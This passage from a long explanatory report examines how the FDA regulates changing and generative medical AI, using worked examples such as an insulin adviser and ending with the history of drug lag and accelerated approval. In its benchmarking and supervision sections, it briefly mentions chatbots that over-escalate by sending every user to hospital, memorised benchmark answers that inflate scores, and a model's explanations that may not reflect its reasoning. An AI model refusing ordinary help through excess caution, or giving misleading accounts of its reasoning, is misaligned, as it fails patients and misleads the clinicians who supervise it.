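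A fixed baseline has its own weakness. If patients have changed so much that the original version now catches only 80% of cases, an update could match it and still perform poorly. An absolute minimum, like the targets Fibresolve had to meet, protects against this.

Congress also requires a company that names a device with a PCCP as its predicate to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. However, if the predicate's maker later obtains clearance for a changed version, that version can also serve as a predicate.

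A worse update could also pass if its maker tested enough versions. An update that is truly three points worse has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If a company tested 20 such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passed would be 40%. Reusing the same patients creates a different problem, because developers gradually learn what works on that particular set. The FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

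A new version can also pass overall while doing worse in a smaller group. If sensitivity rises by two points for 900 patients and falls by ten for the other 100, the overall figure still improves by 0.8 points. But 100 patients are too few to test the smaller group separately against a three-point margin. Even if both versions caught the same number of cases in that group, ordinary disagreement between them would put the lower confidence limit for the difference at about −5 points. A maker who wants to protect small groups therefore has to collect extra data on them.

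### Approving the developer

A change control plan works only for changes that a maker can describe in advance. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA's Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot explored a broader approach, in which the agency would assess the company instead of each product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson. The agency would evaluate a company's record and working methods in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that did well could sell lower-risk software without premarket review and get a shorter review for riskier products. In return, the company would monitor how its products performed in use.

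American law requires evidence about each device, and the FDA had no general power to waive this requirement for companies it trusted. In 2018, Elizabeth Warren and two other senators questioned whether the agency had the authority to run such a programme. The FDA could test the method only within its existing routes, on a small number of products. In its final report in September 2022, it concluded that the approach was not practical under current law and that a new system would need legislation. Three months later, Congress passed the much narrower provision on PCCPs.

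The scientific objection is that good working methods make careless errors less likely but are weak evidence that a particular algorithm helps patients. Johnson & Johnson, for example, owned DePuy, which made the ASR hip implant.

### Testing a system while it learns

Most medical AI developers train a model, freeze it and put it into use. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes "dynamic deployment", in which the system keeps learning from patients and users while a trial follows it. Feedback could come from hospital readmissions, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews or surveys. The people running the system could respond by retraining the model, switching to another supplier, redesigning the screen or teaching staff to use the system better.

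Rosenthal and colleagues treat the model, its users and the surrounding workflow as a single system and judge it by results such as patient outcomes. In principle this covers all four kinds of change, because worse outcomes would show up whatever caused them. The FDA will consider PCCPs for software that updates itself, and its guidance suggests that makers set limits on how far the software can change.

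Rosenthal and colleagues cite adaptive drug trials as a precedent. In the continual reassessment method, introduced more than 30 years ago, researchers update their estimate of a drug's toxicity as results come in and use it to choose the next patient's dose. The comparison is limited because dynamic deployment changes the treatment itself, while these trials study a drug that stays the same.

When a product changes during a trial, it is hard to say which version the result applies to. Suppose a year-long trial has equal numbers of patients in each half. The death rate in the comparison group is 10% throughout, while the rate in the AI group is 12% in the first half and 8% in the second. The trial will find no difference overall, although the early version did harm and the later one saved lives. A trial could also find a benefit on average even though the final version, which is the one other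 hospitals would install, is harmful.

Researchers could record which version each patient had and analyse the versions separately, but each analysis would include far fewer patients. The simplest sepsis trial in the earlier example needed about 4,700 patients whose alarms were visible to staff. If the software changed every month for a year, each version would have about 390 of them. The trial could instead test the whole updating procedure against a control group. Its result would apply to hospitals that adopted the same procedure, though their systems would learn from different patients and could perform differently.

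Consent is difficult as well. A patient who agrees to take part in January may encounter a different system in March. Participants could agree in advance to a range of changes, and American rules already provide for telling them about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. But someone would have to decide which updates are significant, and if the system learns continuously, there is no obvious moment to ask for consent again. Doctors and nurses may need to consent too, since the system learns from their behaviour and may be designed to change it. If the learning never ends, hospitals also need a rule for deciding when research becomes ordinary care.

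Rosenthal and colleagues expect the approach to bring less benefit for predictable tasks such as reading images, and warn that the risks may be too high for surgical robots and fully autonomous systems. Since radiology makes up three-quarters of the FDA's list of authorised AI devices, the approach suits few of them. It is better suited to language models that write notes, but the suppliers of many leading models do not let customers alter them.

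### When a supplier changes the model

Suppliers can change these models, sometimes without a device maker knowing. In August 2026, the FDA asked for ideas on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that also covers how to test such products. The paper is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes.

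Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering a range of controls, from requiring only internal records for some changes to requiring authorisation first for others. A predetermined change control plan could cover some supplier updates, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that changes to generative AI may be difficult to specify fully in advance. A device maker can promise to retrain its software on more scans of the same type, but it cannot describe a model that another company has not built yet. It can still commit to testing the finished product with the new model on the benchmarks it passed before authorisation, and to switching only if it passes again.

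To do this, the maker has to know that an update is coming. The FDA asked about contracts and technical controls, according to Covington. A contract could require the supplier to give notice or keep the maker on a fixed version, though suppliers eventually retire old versions. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices cleared, describes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) its earlier proposal to rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. If the test cases stay the same, this could reveal a new model but not a new scanner or a change in patients. Some makers could avoid the problem by building on a downloaded model and keeping their copy unchanged.

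Even a maker that knows about an update may know little about the model itself. The FDA therefore asked about voluntary "foundation model device master files". A supplier would send the agency confidential information about its model, and device makers could cite it with the supplier's permission even if they had not seen it. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for different groups of patients and commitments about updates. A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

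The lawyer Brigid Bondoc told MedTech Dive that the FDA has a similar arrangement for drugs. A manufacturer of gel capsules may not want to share its recipe, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule to assess a drug that uses it.

Suppliers of AI models may decline to take part. Innolitics quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. The capsule comparison suggests one reason. A capsule manufacturer depends on drug companies and could lose sales by refusing to help them with the FDA, but a company that sells a general-purpose model probably earns most of its money elsewhere. A master file would bring it few customers, while promising notice of updates could slow its releases, and a leak about its training data could help competitors or people suing over copyright.

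Innolitics thinks a supplier could stand out from its rivals by helping device makers through FDA review. Suppliers are most likely to find this persuasive if device makers can choose among several equally good models and refuse to build on any that lacks a file.

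## Should medical chatbots be tested like devices or licensed like doctors?

A master file would give the FDA confidential information about a foundation model, but the agency would still have to judge whether a chatbot built on that model is good enough for patients. Device review starts from a stated intended use and tests the device on a sample of the cases it will meet. Researchers could test the IDx-DR eye software, for example, by recruiting people with diabetes and counting its mistakes. Device review was not designed for a general-purpose chatbot, which might get a question about a rash, then a blood test to interpret, then a message from someone with chest pain. The chatbot's maker may also not claim any medical purpose.

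The FDA has usually relied on testing software with a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it thinks generative AI may have too many of both for that to be practical (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a million ways, before allowing for how the patient words them.

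A random sample of conversations can measure a chatbot's average error rate however many inputs are possible. If a chatbot made a mistake in 5% of its conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But if one conversation in 500 involves an emergency, that sample would include only about two, too few to show how the chatbot handles emergencies. Researchers also cannot draw a random sample before launch if nobody knows what people will use the product for.

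### The case for licensing

New doctors pose a similar problem, since no examiner can test them on every patient they might meet. In the United States, doctors graduate from medical school, pass a national examination in several parts and work under supervision before they practise alone. State medical boards issue their licences and can revoke them.

Several researchers want to adapt this system to AI. The FDA cites three articles as influences: a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026), and articles by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026) and Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to the agency's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. They proposed competency-based regulation modelled on medical training, licensing examinations, supervised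 practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

Examinations, supervised practice, re-evaluation and public reporting would each address a weakness in how clinical AI reaches patients now. Examinations could cover a wide range of tasks instead of one, and supervised practice would reveal problems that arise only when the software is used with real patients. Re-evaluation would be especially useful for a product whose supplier can replace the underlying model. Public reporting would help hospitals that now have to choose products using documents that often omit how the maker tested them.

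A medical licence is much broader than a device authorisation. An American licence generally covers the whole of medicine, so a dermatologist may legally treat heart disease, although hospitals, insurers and the risk of a lawsuit discourage it. A device maker has to provide evidence for each use it claims. A general licence for a chatbot would free its maker from having to define its intended use, but also from having to show that it is good at each thing patients use it for.

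### What the FDA is considering

In its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA borrows the examination and supervised practice from the licensing of doctors, but not the licence itself. The agency would test the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, rather than the foundation model alone. A company could not sell a model for every medical purpose on the basis of one examination.

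The paper lists 26 questions, which the public had until 19 October to answer. It sets no policy, and the FDA states that it does not describe the evidence the agency will expect in future submissions.

The proposed approach begins with a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does. At the lowest level, it gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score. At successively higher levels, it gives information that directs action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The other axis is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples.

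| Function | Activity | Risk on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Information | Low |
| Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department | Information that directs action | High |
| Advising a patient how to adjust basal insulin | Information that directs action | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower than for the stroke treatment |
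| Starting a set of orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher than for the antibiotics |

Lenz of the FDA Law Blog compares the grid to the usual method for managing device risks, which is based on how likely and how severe a harm would be. As software becomes more autonomous, fewer people have a chance to catch a wrong output, so harm becomes more likely.

### Placing an insulin adviser on the grid

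Basal insulin is the long-acting insulin that many people with diabetes inject once or twice a day. Too much can lower blood glucose enough to cause unconsciousness or death, so dosing errors belong near the severe end of the grid.

The software's position on the other axis depends on what it does. Explaining how basal insulin works gives a patient information without directing action, while telling the patient to take 22 units tonight instead of 20 directs action. The software could also prepare a new prescription for a clinician to approve, or change the prescription by itself.

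A maker could not avoid a high rating by adding a disclaimer, because the FDA would judge the substance of the output. A recommendation to inject 22 units of insulin is still a recommendation when the chatbot adds "talk to your doctor." The agency would also consider how a realistic conversation might develop, since a patient may start by asking what basal insulin is and end by asking how much to inject.

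The FDA may place software for patients higher on the consequences axis because patients often can't check what it tells them. A diabetes nurse would probably notice if the software recommended 200 units of insulin instead of 20, but a newly diagnosed patient might not.

This adjustment matters because the order of the activities is debatable. Preparing a prescription for a clinician counts as riskier than advising a patient, even though the clinician may catch an error that the patient would follow. If the consequences of a wrong dose are already at the top of the scale, there is no room to correct this by moving the patient version higher.

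The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the presumption that patient-facing software is riskier. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, wants the FDA to consider how an output leads to a clinical action, how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. These factors are a better test of risk than whether the user is a patient, but they still give a high risk rating to a chatbot whose advice patients use to change their own dose the same day.

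The grid also leaves the maker without a clear list of what to do. Covington notes that the FDA has not said what evidence it would want for each part, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III. The grid does not even settle whether a particular function counts as a device.

### Ten things to examine

Testing would start with benchmarking, in which the maker runs the finished product on many standard cases without involving patients. The FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit the product's purpose and risk. The right-hand column below shows how examiners might apply them to the insulin adviser.

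| Element | What examiners would look for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Prompt escalation, without sending everyone to hospital | A user with very high readings mentions vomiting in passing |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing proper requests | A user asks for a dose for a friend |
| Handling uncertainty | No false confidence, and referral to a clinician when needed | Two glucose meters give very different readings |
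| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | A user has just started steroid tablets, which raise blood glucose |
| Gathering information | Relevant follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion | A user asks for a higher dose without mentioning low readings overnight |
| Calculation | Correct doses and units, and attention to implausible values | A user types "10" without saying which unit the meter uses |
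| Communication | Clear, considerate language that does not encourage blind trust | A user who reads poorly has to repeat the new dose |
| Robustness | Consistent answers across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same request appears in ten different wordings |
| Performance in subgroups | Similar quality across patient groups, dialects and accents | Users with different accents read out the same numbers |
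| Acting through other software | Safe planning, recognition of errors, human approval before irreversible steps | The software has to stop before sending a prescription to a pharmacy |

The unit test shows why a high score for medical knowledge is not enough. Some countries measure glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and others in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A reading of 10 mmol/L equals 180 mg/dL and is usually too high, whereas 10 mg/dL would be a medical emergency. An adviser could know every insulin guideline and still make a dangerous recommendation by assuming the wrong unit.

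The FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure. If 100 of 10,000 conversations involve an emergency, a chatbot that sent every user to hospital would catch all 100 but cause 9,900 needless visits. If it sent everyone with an emergency and only a tenth of the other users, it would still cause 990 needless visits.

### From stored records to real patients

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarks may not show how a product will perform in patient care. It therefore describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, ordered by increasing rigour and patient exposure. It says that not every product would need a prospective study.

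Retrospective evaluation, the least demanding, runs the software on data from past patients, with artificial cases added where real data are scarce. Stored glucose readings can show whether the adviser calculates a sensible dose. But a patient's record contains answers only to the questions somebody asked at the time, so it may lack information the adviser needs, such as whether the patient skipped dinner.

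Shadow deployment, the second method, suits a sepsis alert better than a chatbot. Researchers can hide a recommended dose, but if they hide a chatbot's replies, they cannot learn how the patient would have responded to them. The Chamber has asked the FDA for examples of when shadow testing would provide reliable enough evidence. Such examples would be especially useful for conversational products.

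Trained actors can fill part of this gap. In standardised patient interactions, an actor might describe shakiness and sweating without saying "low blood sugar", and researchers would see whether the adviser recognised the danger. Medical schools test students in a similar way. But actors follow a script, and its writer may not think to include the odd details that confuse software in real life.

In the fourth method, clinician adjudication, clinicians judge how the software handled real cases. The fifth is a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial. For the insulin adviser, researchers could compare patients who use it with patients who receive ordinary care, and count how many in each group have dangerously low blood glucose. Only this fifth method could measure whether patients did better with the adviser than without it.

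Any of these studies needs a pass mark. When there is no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. These standards are very different, because a panel can correct its members' mistakes, while about half of clinicians are by definition worse than the median. The choice should depend partly on which clinicians patients could see without the software. A patient who already sees a diabetes specialist regularly could be harmed by switching to an average adviser.

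Lenz sees a gap at an earlier step. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product must do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and questions whether the new names add clarity.

### How many cases are enough?

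The FDA accepts that some of these studies may be too small to establish effectiveness by the usual statistical standards, and asks how makers should choose sample sizes. A simple rule shows the scale of the difficulty. If independent reviewers find no dangerous errors in *n* cases chosen at random, then at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate of dangerous errors ≈ 3 ÷ n

A chatbot that makes no errors in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. A computer can run 3,000 benchmark cases in a day, but 3,000 sessions with actors playing patients would be slow and expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from artificial conditions. A maker whose chatbot answered 50,000 benchmark questions correctly could still know little about how often real patients leave out the detail that makes a dose dangerous.

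### A language model in front of a fixed algorithm

The FDA cleared UpDoc's software, which follows up with patients between visits, as a medical device on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) route. A language model holds the conversation, while a fixed algorithm applies dosing rules set by the patient's doctor. Innolitics describes the algorithm as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result.

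This design greatly reduces the problem of unlimited inputs. For example, a rule might raise the dose by two units when glucose stays above target for three mornings and lower it after any dangerously low reading. Engineers can test every branch of that rule. The language model only collects the readings and explains the result, so it cannot set a dose that the doctor's rules do not allow.

The model can still cause harm by passing the wrong facts to the algorithm. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the model records 150, the algorithm will follow its rules correctly but may raise a dose that should have stayed the same. The model may also miss a symptom that the rules don't cover. The maker therefore has to test the conversation as well as the algorithm, for example by measuring how often the model records numbers correctly when patients have accents or change their minds.

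The clearance seems to conflict with a statement that MedTech Dive reported nine months later. Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, wrote that the FDA had not yet authorised a device enabled by generative AI. The two are compatible if the agency counts a device as generative only when generative AI produces the medical output. Judging by the design of UpDoc's product, officials may regard the language model as part of the interface, because the fixed algorithm sets the dose. Innolitics instead treats the language model as part of what was cleared, and cites the clearance as proof that a narrow language-model function, supervised by a clinician, can go through the 510(k) route.

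The definition matters in practice because other makers can name UpDoc's product as a predicate. The next product might use the model to select which symptoms to pass to the algorithm, and a later one might use it to suggest exceptions to the rules. Small changes in each generation could together move much of the medical judgement into the language model, just as small losses of accuracy can add up along a predicate chain. The FDA could prevent this by treating any shift of judgement to the model as a difference that raises new questions of safety.

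Companies are developing products in which generative AI does more of the medical work. The FDA has given a handful of these products "breakthrough" status, which offers their makers closer contact with the agency and faster review but does not authorise a sale. Two of them, one from Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports.

### Supervised practice in Utah

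Utah is testing another part of the medical model, in which software must work under supervision before it is allowed to act alone. In a pilot with the company Doctronic, AI renews prescriptions, with doctors supervising its work at first.

Prescription renewal is a sensible first task because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it for some time. But the software still has to detect changes. A blood pressure drug that was safe last year may be dangerous for a patient who has since become pregnant.

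On the FDA's grid, a system like this moves from supervised to autonomous action when doctors stop supervising it, even if its code hasn't changed. Ending supervision should therefore require as much evidence as a new product would. The rule above gives an idea of how much. If doctors reviewed 300 renewals and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% could still be dangerous, or 1,000 in every 100,000. If the doctors noticed only half of the dangerous errors, the limit would be about 2%. Automation bias makes doctors more likely to miss errors as they see more correct renewals, so a pilot could test them by slipping in a few invented renewals with deliberate errors.

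Trainee doctors also make mistakes under supervision, but their supervisors learn more from each case because they can ask the trainee to explain the decision and then watch the same person handle related problems. A language model can also produce an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Do examinations work for software?

Medical examinations were designed for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. This is why a few hundred questions can indicate something about a doctor's knowledge of thousands of conditions. Someone who can work out an insulin dose for a patient with kidney disease can almost certainly convert glucose units, so examiners need not test the easier skill at length. A language model may do the difficult task well and fail the easy one, so its high score is weaker evidence about anything the examination left out.

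The Oxford trial gives another reason for doubt. Members of the public did no better with chatbots than without them, and a written examination would not have revealed this problem because the models would have passed it.

The FDA's proposals partly answer both objections. Examiners would test a chatbot's medical knowledge, its simple calculations, and whether its answers stay consistent when questions are repeated or reworded. Actors or real patients would test how it handles conversation. But makers would need to include testers who resemble the intended users, because an actor who knows how to describe symptoms clearly could make a chatbot look better than it is.

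A more technical problem is that developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which may include public benchmarks and their answers. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and would get 80% of unfamiliar ones right, it will score 86%, enough to meet a regulator's pass mark of 85%. The FDA lists this contamination as a weakness of public benchmarks, along with cases that do not represent real patients and questions now too easy to distinguish good systems from better ones.

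Human examiners keep their questions confidential and regularly replace them, and a regulator could do the same for AI. This conflicts slightly with the goal of letting reviewers compare products directly through shared benchmarks, which the FDA is considering, according to Innolitics. The more often makers run a shared test, the more they learn about its contents, even if nobody publishes the questions. A secret final exam, marked by people independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, would keep most of the benefit.

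### The same mistake for everyone

Doctors do not all make the same mistakes. Imagine 1,000 doctors who each see 2,000 patients a year, and a misconception about a drug that would lead a doctor to harm one patient in 1,000. If 5% of the doctors hold it, it will harm about 100 of the two million patients. Suppose instead that all 1,000 doctors follow the same chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that the chatbot has the misconception. The expected number of injuries is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or about 2,000.

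Ordinary licensing does little about this risk because it is based on the assumption that one bad doctor can harm only a limited number of people. A second opinion also offers less protection when both doctors consult the same model, or two products built on it. These are good reasons to ask for stronger evidence for a chatbot intended for wide use than for an individual doctor, and to introduce the chatbot at a few sites before releasing it everywhere.

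A company can correct a chatbot everywhere with one update, whereas correcting a misconception among doctors can take years of training. But someone has to detect the error first, and reports of device malfunctions are a poor way to do that.

### Who could issue a licence?

The FDA regulates medical products, and states regulate the practice of medicine. A chatbot that diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs seems to belong in both categories. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In November 2024, according to RAPS, some members of an FDA advisory panel also doubted that the agency should get involved, and others thought that responsibility might lie with manufacturers or health systems.

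Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing products before sale appear to fit its existing processes, while its ideas for monitoring products after sale may need new powers. This seems right for a competency test tied to a particular product, because the maker would still submit evidence about that product. A general licence for a model or a company would face the same problem as the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, because the law requires evidence about each device.

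States have the power to license, but a chatbot can operate in every state at once, so its maker might have to satisfy fifty boards with different rules. A state licence also would not replace FDA authorisation for a device that needs it. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, told MedTech Dive that without FDA leadership, companies face either a patchwork of regulations or bad actors and rules written in reaction to them.

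Licensing has an advantage over device law because laws against practising medicine without a licence depend more on what someone does than on what they claim. Under device law, a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can tell a patient to take 22 units of insulin without facing the FDA's proposed examination. If lawmakers applied the licensing principle to software, a company could not avoid regulation merely by saying that its chatbot is not a doctor. They would have to draw the line carefully, because explaining what insulin does is closer to providing reference information than to practising medicine.

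The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes giving AI a doctor's status. In June 2026, its members adopted policies that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* rejects licensing in its title, and the association's November 2026 policy separates AI tools from the practice of medicine. Doctors have a professional interest in that boundary, but accountability is also a good reason for it. A medical board can suspend a doctor, and a patient can sue one. Licensing software as if it were a person could make it less clear which person or company is responsible for a mistake.

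### What the FDA heard

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In its response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots* reports that the association separately asked lawmakers to penalise systems that present themselves as licensed clinicians and to clarify when an AI tool counts as a medical device.

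Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. That is reasonable for faults in the product, but a hospital that ignores the maker's instructions, or uses an insulin adviser designed for adults on children, creates a risk the maker may be unable to control.

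The Chamber supports the idea of a risk grid but does not want it to become a new classification system or to be used to automatically determine which route a device must take. It argues that the line between information and direction is unclear, so two companies could classify similar products differently. If a small difference in wording leads to a much heavier burden, companies may design products to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. The Chamber wants objective criteria with worked examples from several areas of medicine.

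The paper also argues against the word "competency" because it could imply a general, human-like ability. It recommends that makers instead test systems on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and report where they are unreliable. The FDA's ten elements already require something close to this. The name still matters because patients who hear that a chatbot has passed a doctor's examination may trust it with problems it was never tested on.

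Device companies disagree about how much new regulation they need. In January 2025, before the FDA published its August paper, the trade group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Vakili praised the FDA's paper. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, considers guidance specific to generative AI helpful but not critical.

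Patient and consumer groups are more concerned about gaps in oversight. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, Public Citizen asked for requirements specific to generative AI devices, including new monitoring after sale and detailed information for users. Gil Abinader's proposal would cover the products that people already use for medical advice, which the FDA's paper largely does not address.

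Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the FDA plans to develop policy, but the agency had announced no draft guidance by early December. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Until the FDA has a policy for generative AI, companies can ask it about their own products before they apply, and others will learn from each decision, like the one on UpDoc, what the agency will accept.

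## How much proof can wait until the product is in use?

While the FDA decides what evidence to require for generative AI, patients go without some products that would help them and some that would harm them. Premarket trials have the same effect, since a two-year trial keeps a drug off the market for two years whether it is harmful or effective. The harm from delay is harder to see than the harm from a bad drug. Parents could eventually trace a child's malformed limbs to thalidomide, but when someone dies before an effective drug goes on sale, nobody can tell whether it would have saved that patient. Regulators therefore have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying an effective one.

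### The drug lag

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses caused by the 1962 drug amendments. He used the pattern of drug launches before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced afterwards without the law. The actual number fell from roughly 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole fall. He also concluded that before 1962 patients had lost very little to ineffective or unsafe drugs compared with what they gained from new ones.

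Critics replied that drug launches had peaked in the late 1950s and were already falling when Congress acted. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the one Peltzman estimated.

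Peltzman's second conclusion is weaker. It relied partly on doctors' prescribing, assuming that they would soon abandon a drug that did not work. But when the FDA reviewed the older drugs, it judged about a third of them ineffective, even though doctors had prescribed them for years.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, popularised the term "drug lag" in the same period by showing that many drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans. Some of the delayed drugs were valuable, including several beta blockers for heart disease. Britain also had practolol, which went on sale there in 1970 but was not sold in the United States. In 1975 its maker withdrew the tablets because they had damaged some patients' eyes, in a few cases blinding them, and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others. The lag therefore deprived Americans of valuable drugs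 but also protected them from practolol, and in 1970 nobody knew which of the delayed drugs would prove harmful.

Part of the lag arose because the FDA had too few reviewers, not because of how much evidence it required. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more, and within several years a typical review took about one year instead of two. Most new drugs now reach American patients first. Before regulators lower a standard of proof to save time, they should check how much of the delay comes from applications waiting for a reviewer.

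### AIDS and accelerated approval

People dying of AIDS did the most to change the FDA's mind about waiting for proof before giving patients access to drugs. In 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The FDA approved it in March 1987. But AZT was toxic and its benefit wore off, and patients wanted access to the next drugs before the trials finished. In October 1988, more than a thousand protesters organised by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters. They had a strong argument, because a patient with perhaps a year to live could not wait three years for a trial to finish.

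The agency first widened access to experimental drugs for patients who could not join a trial. In 1992 it adopted accelerated approval, which has three main requirements:

- the drug treats a serious condition;
- it offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments;
- it has an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.

The company still needs good trials before approval. It can postpone only the proof that improving the surrogate measure helps patients, which it must supply through a confirmatory trial after launch. If that trial fails, or the company does not run it properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

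For HIV, the surrogate was often the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. This was a reasonable but imperfect choice. In the Concorde trial, published in 1993, some people with HIV but no symptoms started AZT immediately, while others waited. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

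Results like this divided the activists. In 1994, members of the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, urged the FDA not to give the first protease inhibitor accelerated approval without a larger trial. They had fought for early access, then found that doctors had several new drugs and little idea how to use them. But later HIV drugs saved many lives, and the leukaemia drug imatinib, which received accelerated approval in 2001, also proved very effective.

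### How often does the proof arrive?

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 applications granted accelerated approval since 1992 had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, the planned completion date had passed. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs whose trials were overdue.

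A 2024 study in *JAMA* by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Companies had withdrawn ten uses, and seven were still unresolved. The FDA had converted the other 29 to regular approval, so at least nine stayed on the market without showing either benefit. Some of those drugs probably do help, since a trial can show slower tumour growth years before it could show longer survival. But the promise in 1992 was that companies would prove a benefit to patients, and they have done so for fewer than half of these uses.

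A company has little reason to finish testing a drug quickly once the drug is on sale. And when their doctor can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

Withdrawing a failed drug has been slow too. Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019, its confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and the agency did not withdraw it until April 2023.

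### Aducanumab

The most disputed accelerated approval was for aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two identical phase 3 trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which were visible on scans but usually caused no symptoms.

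In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the one positive trial of aducanumab could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using the accelerated route and accepting a reduction in plaques as a surrogate for benefit to patients. It had not asked the advisers about that option, and three of them resigned. Biogen set an initial price of $56,000 a year and had until about 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

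The FDA argued that patients had very few options and that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help. Critics replied that earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed, including semagacestat, which made patients worse. Their better objection was that accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has measured yet, and Biogen had already measured it in two large trials, with conflicting results.

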